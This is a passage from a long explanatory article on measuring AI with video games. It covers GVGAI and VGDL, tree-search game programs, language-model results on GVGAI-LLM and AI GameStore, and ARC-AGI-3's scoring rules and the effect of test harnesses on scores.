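    ghost  > RandomNPC
    avatar > MovingAvatar
  InteractionSet
    avatar wall  > stepBack
    ghost wall   > stepBack
    gem avatar   > killSprite scoreChange=1
    avatar ghost > killSprite
  TerminationSet
    SpriteCounter stype=gem limit=0 win=True
    SpriteCounter stype=avatar limit=0 win=False
  LevelMapping
    w > wall
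    g > gem
    n > ghost
    A > avatar
```

The "avatar" is the player's character, and `killSprite` removes the first of the two objects named on its line. The player wins when no gems are left and loses when the avatar is gone. A level is a drawing in the same characters, with dots for empty floor:

```
wwwwwwwwww
wg.nA...gw
w........w
wwwwwwwwww
```

Swapping two words in the last collision rule, to make it `ghost avatar > killSprite`, would let the player remove the ghost by touching it. The planning contest gives programs the objects' positions but not this file, so they have to use the forward model to determine what happens when two objects touch.

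### One decision in 40 milliseconds

In the level above, the nearest gem is three steps to the left, but the ghost is in the way. The other gem is four steps to the right. A program has 40 milliseconds to choose a move. If simulating one step of the game takes 0.04 milliseconds, the program can simulate 1,000 steps, or 100 sequences of ten moves each.

Suppose the program uses Monte Carlo tree search and counts a sequence as 1 if it collects a gem, 0.5 if the avatar merely survives and 0 if the avatar dies. It could divide its simulations equally among the possible first moves, but that would waste many of them on bad ones. Instead it next tries the move with the highest value of

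average result + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of simulations so far and *n* is the number that began with this move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. After 60 simulations, the three useful moves might look like this:

| First move | Simulations | Average result | Average plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Right | 30 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
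| Down | 20 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The next simulation therefore starts with a move to the right. If the averages stay the same, three more tries of "right" shrink its bonus enough that the program tries "down" again. As its tree grows, the program uses the same rule to choose the second and later moves of a sequence. When time runs out, it plays the first move it has tried most often, which here is almost certainly "right", and starts again from the new state. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds to answer, the avatar does nothing for that step, and if it takes longer than 50, the program is disqualified.

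Because the ghost can take many paths, the same moves can lead to different results. A program that stores predicted states in its tree may keep only one of those paths. OLETS, which Adrien Couëtoux wrote, stores only the moves and simulates them again each time, so its averages cover many paths.

Neither method finds distant rewards easily. Suppose the player had to fetch a key and carry it to a door, and only one sequence of 30 moves would work. With five possible actions per step, that sequence would be one of 5³⁰, or about 10²¹. Extra time helps little. Thirty times as many simulations would let an exhaustive search look only about two moves further ahead, since 5² is 25. In an experiment that Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe, a tree-search program with up to 30 times the normal budget improved only marginally, by losing less often rather than winning more games.

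### No program was best everywhere

For each contest, the organisers ranked the programs separately in ten games, mainly by how often they won. In each game, they awarded 25 points for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third, 12 for fourth and so on. This system favours programs that do fairly well in many games over those that excel in a few. A program that came fourth in every game would collect 120 points, while one that won four games and finished outside the top ten in the rest would collect 100.

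OLETS won the first contest in 2014. The organisers' sample Monte Carlo tree search program came third of 18, so a simple general method was already competitive. The most successful program after that was YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player planning contests held up to 2018. It could play a wide range of games partly because it chooses between two search methods after checking whether the game involves chance. If the game has no chance element, YOLOBOT searches systematically for a winning sequence, spreading the work over many steps. Otherwise, it uses Monte Carlo tree search.

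Other methods also did well in some games and badly in others. A search that discards any predicted state containing nothing new beat Monte Carlo tree search in many games, but puzzles required a version that looked for new pairs of facts. Repeating each action for several steps let programs search further ahead and win some games they otherwise always lost, but made them worse on average. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, even the best programs rarely won more than about half of their games in a contest, and in many games they hardly ever won.

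The rankings also depended on the simulator's accuracy. When researchers made this forward model inaccurate, YOLOBOT did very badly and the organisers' simple example programs ranked highest. A program can therefore be general across games and still depend on an accurate simulator, just as the winning Mario program depended on predicting every jump exactly.

### Language models on the same games

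*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the framework for language models. At each step the model receives a text map like the one above, with a key to the symbols, a list of coordinates, the available actions and the rules translated into English. The original contest withheld the rules. The model has no simulator, and in the main test it also had no record of earlier steps. The game paused until the model answered.

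The team first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on all 118 games. It won about 10% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. The team then tested nine models on six games, with five attempts at each of five levels. The table compares the three best models with GPT-4o-mini, two search programs and PPO, a reinforcement-learning program that the team trained.

| Win rate (%) | *Aliens* | *Boulderdash* | *Escape* | *RealSokoban* | *Sokoban* | *Zelda* |
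|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 |
| DeepSeek R3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| PPO | 64 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Li, Lin and colleagues conclude that the search programs were strongest overall, but Gemini 3 Flash and OLETS have exactly the same average over the six games, 54%. Gemini did better in *Escape*, a navigation game, and in *Sokoban*, where the player pushes boxes and one bad push can make the level impossible. OLETS did better in *Boulderdash*, where rocks fall and enemies move quickly. In *RealSokoban*, which has harder levels designed by people, only DeepSeek won more than one attempt in 25. These models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so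 the zeros in *Boulderdash* are weak evidence about what current models can do.

The equal averages also depend on the language models having much more time to think. The search programs had 0.04 seconds per move, while Gemini 2.5 Pro typically took 28 seconds and DeepSeek's reasoning model 166. At the contest's original speed, about 700 steps would pass while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose one move.

The team also measured the share of "meaningful" steps, which change the score or the game world and are not undone within a few moves. Their overall score averages this share with the win rate, the reward and the number of steps (fewer is better). This score can be misleading and is harder to interpret than the win rate. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 in *Brainman*, where it never won, and 0.35 in *Surround*, where it won every time.

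The errors were often basic. Models confused rows with columns, or treated distant objects on the same line as adjacent. When their character picked up a key, its symbol on the map changed, and some models concluded that it had disappeared. Others kept walking into a wall that had a key behind it. In lost games, the character's longest stay in one place averaged 137 steps, compared with 14 in games the models won. The set-up may have contributed to this, because a model without memory that has just walked into a wall receives nearly the same text again and is likely to give the same answer.

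When the team gave six of the models a record of earlier play, the effect varied. Llama 3.2 90B won none of 25 attempts at *Aliens* without the record and 13 of 25 with it, while o3-mini's win rate in *Sokoban* fell from 52% to 16%. Li, Lin and colleagues treat such differences as noise because none was statistically significant, but each of their tests compared only five attempts with five others. When Llama's *Aliens* results are pooled, chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 100,000, if the attempts were independent. The record probably did help Llama in *Aliens*, even if it hurt o3-mini, a stronger model, in *Sokoban*.

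### How new is a new game?

The strongest argument for GVGAI is that its organisers can replace the test games faster than anyone can overfit to them. *GVGAI-LLM* instead took its games from the existing collection. Several of them imitate famous titles, and the *RealSokoban* levels come from an older public set, so the models' training data may have included the games or their solutions. Games written after a model's training ended would give a cleaner result, and VGDL makes them easy to produce.

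Easily produced games are not always good tests, though. Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015) report in *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* that they had earlier found games designed by people to separate strong programs from weak ones better than random or mutated games did. New VGDL games also share many features with old ones, such as objects worth collecting, objects that kill the player, and portals that release more objects. A programmer who has studied the public games can write a program that expects these features. Perez-Liebana and colleagues note that a truly new game may depend on features nobody has thought of.

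Working out the rules of such a game is an ability in itself. In *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026) asked language models to reconstruct the VGDL rules of nine games from records of play. Models that described what caused what before writing the rules won up to 81% of blind comparisons with models that wrote the rules directly. These comparisons show which method came closer to the real rules, but a winning set of rules can still contain mistakes.

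The framework's convenience also limits what it can test. The list of objects removes the need for perception, and although *Sokoban* requires careful planning, none of these small levels resembles a full game of *Civilization*. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that VGDL's narrow vocabulary limits how complex games can be and makes it hard to write ones that people enjoy. They proposed opening the framework to games written in any suitable programming language.

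## AI GameStore: comparing models with people on 100 new games

GVGAI's small games are quick to write, but few people would choose to play them. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) started instead from already popular games. They had a language model rebuild 100 of them as short browser games, then compared seven models with 106 people.

### Games as a sample of human abilities

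Ying and colleagues define a human game as one that people designed for people to play. They call the space of all such games, including those not yet invented, the "Multiverse of Human Games", and give more weight to games that people are more likely to create and pass on. Without that weighting, a random sample of all the games a computer could run would consist almost entirely of games nobody would want to play.

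The argument for AI GameStore starts from the idea that people and other animals learn through play. People make games out of situations they face, such as conflict, navigation and negotiation, and the games that spread are the ones others can learn and enjoy. Together, human games should therefore exercise nearly every human skill. A machine that could learn a representative sample of them as well as a typical person, with the same amount of play, would have something close to human general intelligence.

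The word "representative" is the weak point, because popular games don't necessarily use abilities in proportion to their importance in life, even if every ability appears in some game. Timing and movement are the main demand in 39 of the team's 100 games, and social reasoning in only one. These counts reflect what sells on phones and which games the team could adapt, so they are little evidence of how much of human intelligence is social.

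### From the charts to a playable game

The original games would have made a poor test because copyright prevents researchers from distributing them, they run on many different systems, and models may have read their walkthroughs. To find games to rewrite in JavaScript, the team collected the top 100 games in five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, or 7,500 chart entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam, the largest PC game store. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to select games that a person could play within a few minutes, a programmer could write in JavaScript, and a tester could score, and to exclude games that need specialist knowledge, such as poker.

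Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new game from each description. The games had to use only the keyboard, allow pausing, have several levels and award more points as the player progressed. The model wrote scripts that simulated play and used them to find and fix bugs. A researcher then played the game and described any problems in ordinary language, and the model changed the code. This took about five rounds, or half an hour, per game.

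To check whether the adapted games resembled their originals, the team had 25 people play an adapted game and then watch one clip of the original and one of an unrelated game. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how similar the mechanics were to those of the adapted game, they rated the original 86 and the unrelated game 17.

The same method can produce variants of a game. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. A student proposed letting the cat roam freely and chase the mouse on sight, so that the player also has to think about what the cat can see. The team did not use these variants in the reported scores, but they could replace games that leak into training data. To limit such leaks, the team published only ten of the 100 games.

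### Two minutes of play, with a pause every second

The human players came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each person played ten different games, once each, for two minutes per game. That makes 1,060 attempts across the 100 games, so the human standard for each game comes from only ten or eleven people.

The models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused after each second of play. At each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots, its recent actions and its notes. It then chose the key presses for the next second, which was divided into five steps of 0.2 seconds. Many models needed at least 20 minutes to get through the 120 pauses.

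Points mean different things in different games, so the team rescaled each result:

score = 100 × (model's points / median human's points),

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. A model that collects 300 points where the median person collects 2,000 scores 15. Suppose it gets nothing in a second game, which counts as 1, and beats the median person in a third with a score of 120. The ordinary average is 45. The team used the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root:

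(15 × 1 × 120)^(1/3) ≈ 12.

This prevents one easy game from hiding failures in the others. The table gives the results for all 100 games.

| Model | Geometric mean (median human = 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.3 | 5.9–11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7 | 5.5–10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 5.4–10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1 | 5.1–9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 4.4–8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.9 | 4.3–7.8 |
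| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.7 | 3.4–6.4 |

The differences between the first six are not statistically significant. The gap between all seven models and people is far larger than the uncertainty.

The models scored below 1% of the human median in 30 to 40 of the games and between 10% and 30% in most of the others, so a score of 7 does not mean that a model typically plays at 7% of the human level. A model that scored 1 in 35 games and 20 in the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 7.0 and an ordinary average of 13. The result also depends on the arbitrary minimum score. If complete failures counted as 0.1 instead of 1, the same model's geometric mean would drop to 3.1.

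Ying and colleagues also state that the best models scored below 10% of the human average in most games. This would require scores between 1% and 10% in at least 10 to 20 games, in addition to the games the models failed almost completely. That is possible, but a geometric mean below 10 does not prove it.

### Which games the models found hard

Three members of the team rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities. World-model learning means working out rules that the description leaves out, as in *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Memory means using information that is no longer on the screen. Planning means thinking several steps ahead, as in *Water Sort*, where the player pours coloured liquids between tubes until each tube holds one colour.

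The next table groups 98 of the games by their main demand.

| Main demand | Games | Models' geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and movement | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Several equally | 29 | 4.7 |

In a second analysis, Ying and colleagues grouped all the games that require a given ability, even if it is not the main one. They concluded that memory, planning and world-model learning were the models' greatest weaknesses. The evidence on memory is the weakest. No game depends mainly on it, and the average memory rating is only 0.2 out of 5. If the ratings are whole numbers, at most about 20 games can need any memory, and a model may fail those for other reasons. For planning and world-model learning, the first table row that isolates each ability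 is based on three or four games.

Slow reactions probably don't explain the overall gap. In games that need little or no timing, the models' averages ranged from 5.9 to 8.2, about the same as in the full set. The recorded mistakes also point to other causes. In the *Water Sort* game, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, although the game never allowed it. People made the same mistake at first but soon stopped. In a game based on *Angry Birds*, where the player launches birds at targets, GPT-5.2 often fired horizontally, as if there were no gravity, and sometimes away from the target.

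### A later result

All seven models predate the leading systems of December 2026. Ying and colleagues later tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 on the ten public games. It scored 12.5, while Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9 on the same games with the original harness. They take this as evidence that a better harness can raise scores considerably, but the model had changed too, so either could be responsible. With only ten games, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.1 to 16.9, which includes the new score. The public games also require more than twice as much planning as the full set, according to the team's ratings.

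The ranking of the seven original models agreed closely with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Spearman's ρ of 0.94, compared with 0.26 in StarSkirmish). The seven range from a small open model to companies' flagship models, so they are easier to rank than nine strong models of similar ability. If games and general tests keep producing the same order, AI GameStore will add little to what we know about which model is best, but it will still measure how far the best model is from a person.

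### The top-100 test

Togelius and several colleagues, including Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle, proposed a much harder test in a 2026 position paper. A system would have to learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store in about as much playing time as a person needs, without having trained on the game before. They describe this as a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting", in a passage quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

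The proposal is attractive because it would block most of earlier programs' shortcuts. Baumgarten's Mario program needed a copy of the game engine, AlphaStar needed a large archive of human games, and many language models rely on a harness written for one game. Commercial games rarely come with a fast simulator, a limit on playing time rules out millions of practice matches, and the charts change too often for developers to prepare for every game. The test is also fair in one respect, since a game with millions of players is certainly learnable. To pass, a system would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, in games that no researcher had selected.

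Togelius and colleagues doubt that current methods could do this. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from Togelius's university, NYU Tandon, summarises their reasons. Programs trained by reinforcement learning fit their training games so closely that changing the colours or positions on the screen can make them fail. Planning programs depend on a simulator. Language models were trained mostly on text, with few sequences of game states and actions.

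### Why programming is different

In NYU Tandon's interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discusses the paradox that a model can produce a playable game from one prompt but fail to play one. For example, in AI GameStore, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 100 games with some human help, but Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from the same company, scored under 8% of the human level at playing them.

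The position paper's explanation is that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules, a definite goal and immediate feedback. If a program crashes, an error message usually identifies the line, so the programmer can fix it and try again within seconds. Credit assignment, or working out which decisions led to the result, is much harder in a long strategy game. Models have also trained on enormous amounts of code.

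This leaves open what models would need to play well. If they mainly lack examples, training on records of people playing should help, as training on code did for programming. But if they cannot build up knowledge over many hours of play, more examples will not be enough. NYU Tandon's account gives both reasons and suggests that closing the gap would probably take entirely new architectures. Models became good at programming through extensive training, which gives some support to the first explanation. But checking a short program takes almost no time or computation, whereas a model may have to play a commercial game for hours to find out whether a plan worked.

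A model may also be able to pass the test by learning a game's rules through play, then writing a search program to choose its moves. In StarSkirmish, models wrote complete *StarCraft* bots in an hour, though they could read the source code of other bots first.

The contrast with programming also weakens a broader conclusion in NYU Tandon's account, that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. Plenty of real work is more like programming than *Super Mario Bros.*, with written instructions, time to think and checkable results. Failure at unfamiliar games is good evidence that a model's ability is not fully general, but it doesn't reliably predict how useful the model will be in a particular job.

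### Thirty-seven hours against ten

According to Popular Science, earlier studies found that a program using curiosity-based reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations, may need four million keyboard interactions to finish a game. That is about 37 hours of play at 30 interactions a second. A person usually works out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

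Measured in hours, the program is therefore only about four times slower. The gap is larger in actions. A person pressing keys 300 times a minute, about as fast as the quicker *StarCraft* players in the AlphaStar study, would make 180,000 presses in ten hours, and the program would need 22 times as many. But the human and program figures measure different achievements, because understanding a game's mechanics is much easier than finishing the game. NYU Tandon's account allows a skilled person "perhaps tens of hours" to learn a new game, and by that standard a program that finished one in 37 hours would not be slow.

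AlphaStar needed far more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime. DeepMind's Atari networks are a clearer example of slow learning, since a person can grasp the basic idea of most Atari games in minutes.

### What would count as winning?

Many of the most popular games have no obvious end. Dota and Grand Theft Auto lead SteamDB's *Popular Game Franchises on Steam*, a list ordered by the number of positive reviews. Dota is played in separate matches between two teams, so a player can win a match but never finish the game, and the chance of winning depends on the opponents. Grand Theft Auto has a story with an ending, but many people spend most of their time on other things. Popular Science raises the same problem with *Red Dead Redemption*, a Western whose missions have clear goals but which has no clear goal as a whole.

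Testers could avoid having to define victory by comparing the system with people. For example, they could compare its rank or progress after 20 hours with the median new player's. They would still have to choose what to measure, because a system that collects money efficiently in Grand Theft Auto might not be able to follow the story.

A programmer who writes under the name vjeux avoided the difficulty by choosing a single game with a clear ending. He offered $10,000 for an AI that could win *Gambonanza*, a turn-based game inspired by chess, with no prior knowledge of it. He had beaten the game himself in about two hours. The AI may see only the screen and use only the mouse, and it must reach the win screen at standard difficulty without human help. It may write code and look up how to build a chess program, but not how to play *Gambonanza*. If the game's strategies turn up in models' training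 data, vjeux may switch to a similar game. A hundred sets of rules like these would make the larger proposal precise, but someone would have to write each set.

### Does experience give people an unfair advantage?

An adult who opens a new game already knows that objects fall, keys open doors and enemies should be avoided. Most adults have also played other games. Togelius and colleagues themselves argue that designers tailor games to human intuition and common sense. A machine with equal general ability could therefore do worse than a person because its experience is different.

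But models have prior knowledge too, since they have read about more games than any person could play. The objection is serious if the test is meant to measure pure learning speed, because neither side starts from nothing. It matters less if the test is meant to show whether a system can do what a typical person can do in an unfamiliar game. People also use prior experience in the real world, and nobody subtracts it when judging their competence.

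*DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering a game's rules through play, rebuilt five games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so that they no longer required perception or spatial reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer steps than the model did. The comparison is rough because the rebuilt games could not reproduce the originals' logic exactly, but it suggests that some of people's advantage in unfamiliar games comes from perception and spatial reasoning rather than from working out rules.

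### Two minutes are not a full game

AI GameStore and the top-100 proposal start from similar charts but test very different things. A player can learn which key makes a character jump in two minutes, but that is too short to discover that a choice made on the first day has ruined a farm by the third winter. The people who judged the adaptations saw only 30 seconds of each original, so their ratings don't measure what those games require after ten hours. The selection process had already removed games that nobody could reasonably play within minutes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the collection lacks long games and has too few narrative, simulation and real-time strategy games.

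A very low score on the short games is still informative, because a player who cannot aim a bird or sort coloured liquids will struggle with longer games that require the same skills. A high score would be much weaker evidence about full games. Even the short games require a lot of computation, with 120 model calls for every two minutes of play. At that rate, a ten-hour game would require 36,000 calls, and at the pace of AI GameStore's slower runs it would take at least 100 hours. The top-100 proposal would therefore have to specify whether "playing time" includes the pauses.

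### Claims that later results have overtaken

Language models can now succeed at some small games they haven't seen before, although Togelius and colleagues write in the position paper that pitting a model against an unseen game leads to "almost certain failure". *Reason to Play* (2026) compared people with eight language models trained to reason at length, in games they had to learn by playing. The models solved between 11% and 65% of the levels, and their rate of progress was comparable to people's. A reinforcement-learning program solved 28%. The best models came close to people in some simple games of collecting and avoiding, but were far behind in *Lemmings*, where the player has to coordinate several characters.

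Togelius was even harsher about language models in the NYU Tandon interview: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." But in tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash matched the best search program on average, though it took far more time per move.

The claim that models cannot accumulate knowledge through play also needs qualifying. In RealtimeBench, Jev played better with instructions that GPT-6.1-sol wrote after studying Jev's failures. The improvement came between attempts at short tasks, so it does not show that a model could keep improving through 30 hours of one game.

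People also still outperform models on some tests of discovery. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, reports that models had a 20% success rate on one tier of *DiG-bench* that individual people completed in full. He expects models to match people on the whole test by the middle of 2027. The top-100 challenge would remain unmet even then, because *DiG-bench* does not require a system to learn a full commercial game from the screen.

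## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In AI GameStore, the models received a description of each game. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the player neither the rules nor the goal. The best language model scored 0.5% at launch, and by November one had scored 100%.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The test is based on *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation. The paper proposes measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a person or machine acquires new skills, rather than by how well it performs a particular task. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. AlphaStar was highly skilled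 at StarCraft II but learned slowly.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Learning uses time, data and computing power, and may involve risk, but the foundation measures efficiency only by counting actions, meaning moves that affect the game. A model can compute for an hour or simulate a hundred plans, and only the moves it makes are counted. This penalises blind trial and error and puts people and machines on one scale, but it ignores the time and computing power used to choose each move.

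The designers also tried to limit how much prior knowledge could help. The games require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the understanding that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they do not use green to mean "go". This partly answers the objection that people have an unfair advantage in games built around everyday common sense, although someone who has played many puzzle games will still make better guesses about what to try.

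### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, as in paused play. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine the rules learned earlier.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tested whether one program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. They also tested the games with players that chose random moves, to make sure nobody could get past the tutorial level by luck.

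### One game, from first probe to solution

In the public game cd82, for example, the player must discover the rules. The screen shows a container and, in the top-left corner, a small picture. Models receive instructions that begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and a list of the available actions, but no other help.

A sensible player starts by pressing keys to see what they do. The third key turns the container. The fifth dips it in paint, and the side that receives the colour depends on which way the container is facing. The player still doesn't know the goal. The picture in the corner could be a map, a decoration or a target. To find out, the player can turn the container so that each dip makes the painting look more like the picture. If the level ends when the two match, the picture was the target, and the player can plan the next level instead of experimenting.

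ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of 11 testers finished all six levels of the game, and two never got past the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By its fourth action it had identified that the third key turned the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

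### Scoring one level

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the level score under the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* is

min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²).

Suppose the baseline on a level of cd82 is 12 actions and a model takes 15, three of them wasted on a wrong guess about the paint. It scores (12/15)², or 64%. With 24 actions it would score 25%. If it doesn't finish the level, it scores nothing, and testers stop a run once the model has used five times as many actions as the typical person.

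The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weight of the levels completed. A model that plays the first four levels of a six-level game perfectly and gets stuck on the fifth therefore scores

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 10/21 ≈ 48%.

The final score is the average over all the games. If every game had six levels, a model would score 0.5% by solving only the first level of about six of the 55 semi-private games at human speed.

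### How good is the human baseline?

The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, each playing a game only once. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation's table lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players solved every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten testers finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

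The baseline for a level is also the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck are excluded. A forum critic, momom2, called the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning the foundation had chosen its measure to produce the result. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The criticism of the headline comparison is therefore fair, though 48% was still about a hundred times the best model's score in March.

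momom2 also argued that the score is nearly binary and can't show superhuman play. It isn't binary, since a model that takes 26% more actions than the baseline on every level still gets about 63%. The point about superhuman play is right. A player needs only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline to reach the cap of 1.15, and anything better earns no more. The foundation had already softened the measure in one respect. Its first baseline was the second-best person on each level, and the change to the median, along with a higher cap, raised scores by about half a percentage point.

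### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that only a system "built from a completely new paradigm" would master the test, but language models mastered it within months.

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard-harness scores of the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reported the results the foundation released on 4 December. The other scores come from the foundation's launch report, its announcement about GPT-6 Astra and ARC Prize's *Results*.

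| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's results page lists one score per model without naming the harness. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, because it is far above the model's score with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two with the adapters. As with the paused and live versions of Mario, the ranking depends on the test conditions.

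Smaller and cheaper models haven't caught up. Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, in which the player infers a pattern from a few example grids. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 2.6%. Finding a pattern in supplied examples is evidently much easier for such a model than deciding what to try.

### What each harness keeps

*ARC-AGI-3*'s standard harness is deliberately simple. It sends the model the current frame as text and carries forward only any notes the model writes. A provider adapter uses the model company's own software interface, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter has the model summarise it, which is called *compaction*.

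OpenAI drew attention to the difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. One public level takes a person about 50 actions, so a model that needed as many could lose the record of its first experiments before it finished.

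GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction switched on, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra under both setups. The scores and rounded costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness (thousand $) | Cost, provider adapter (thousand $) |
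|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter, probably because a model that remembers the rules doesn't have to rediscover them every turn. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, since better plans needed fewer actions and therefore fewer requests.

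*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a better record of the game itself. In the 167 cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times faster.

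The scoring formula widens the gap because it squares the inefficiency when a model forgets a rule and has to use actions testing it again. It also gives the most weight to the later levels, which depend most on remembering what happened before. A model that runs out of actions on level 5 of a six-level game gets nothing for levels 5 and 6, which carry more than half the weight.

Constantin's headline nevertheless overstates the harness's effect. With the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the adapter raised Astra's score by another 37 points. With the same settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, on easier games. Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is unfair, because only Astra had the adapter.

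### Is the adapter fair?

The foundation had good reason to avoid elaborate harnesses, because a score achieved with one partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built it. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but it scored 0% on the game bp35 with or without the harness.

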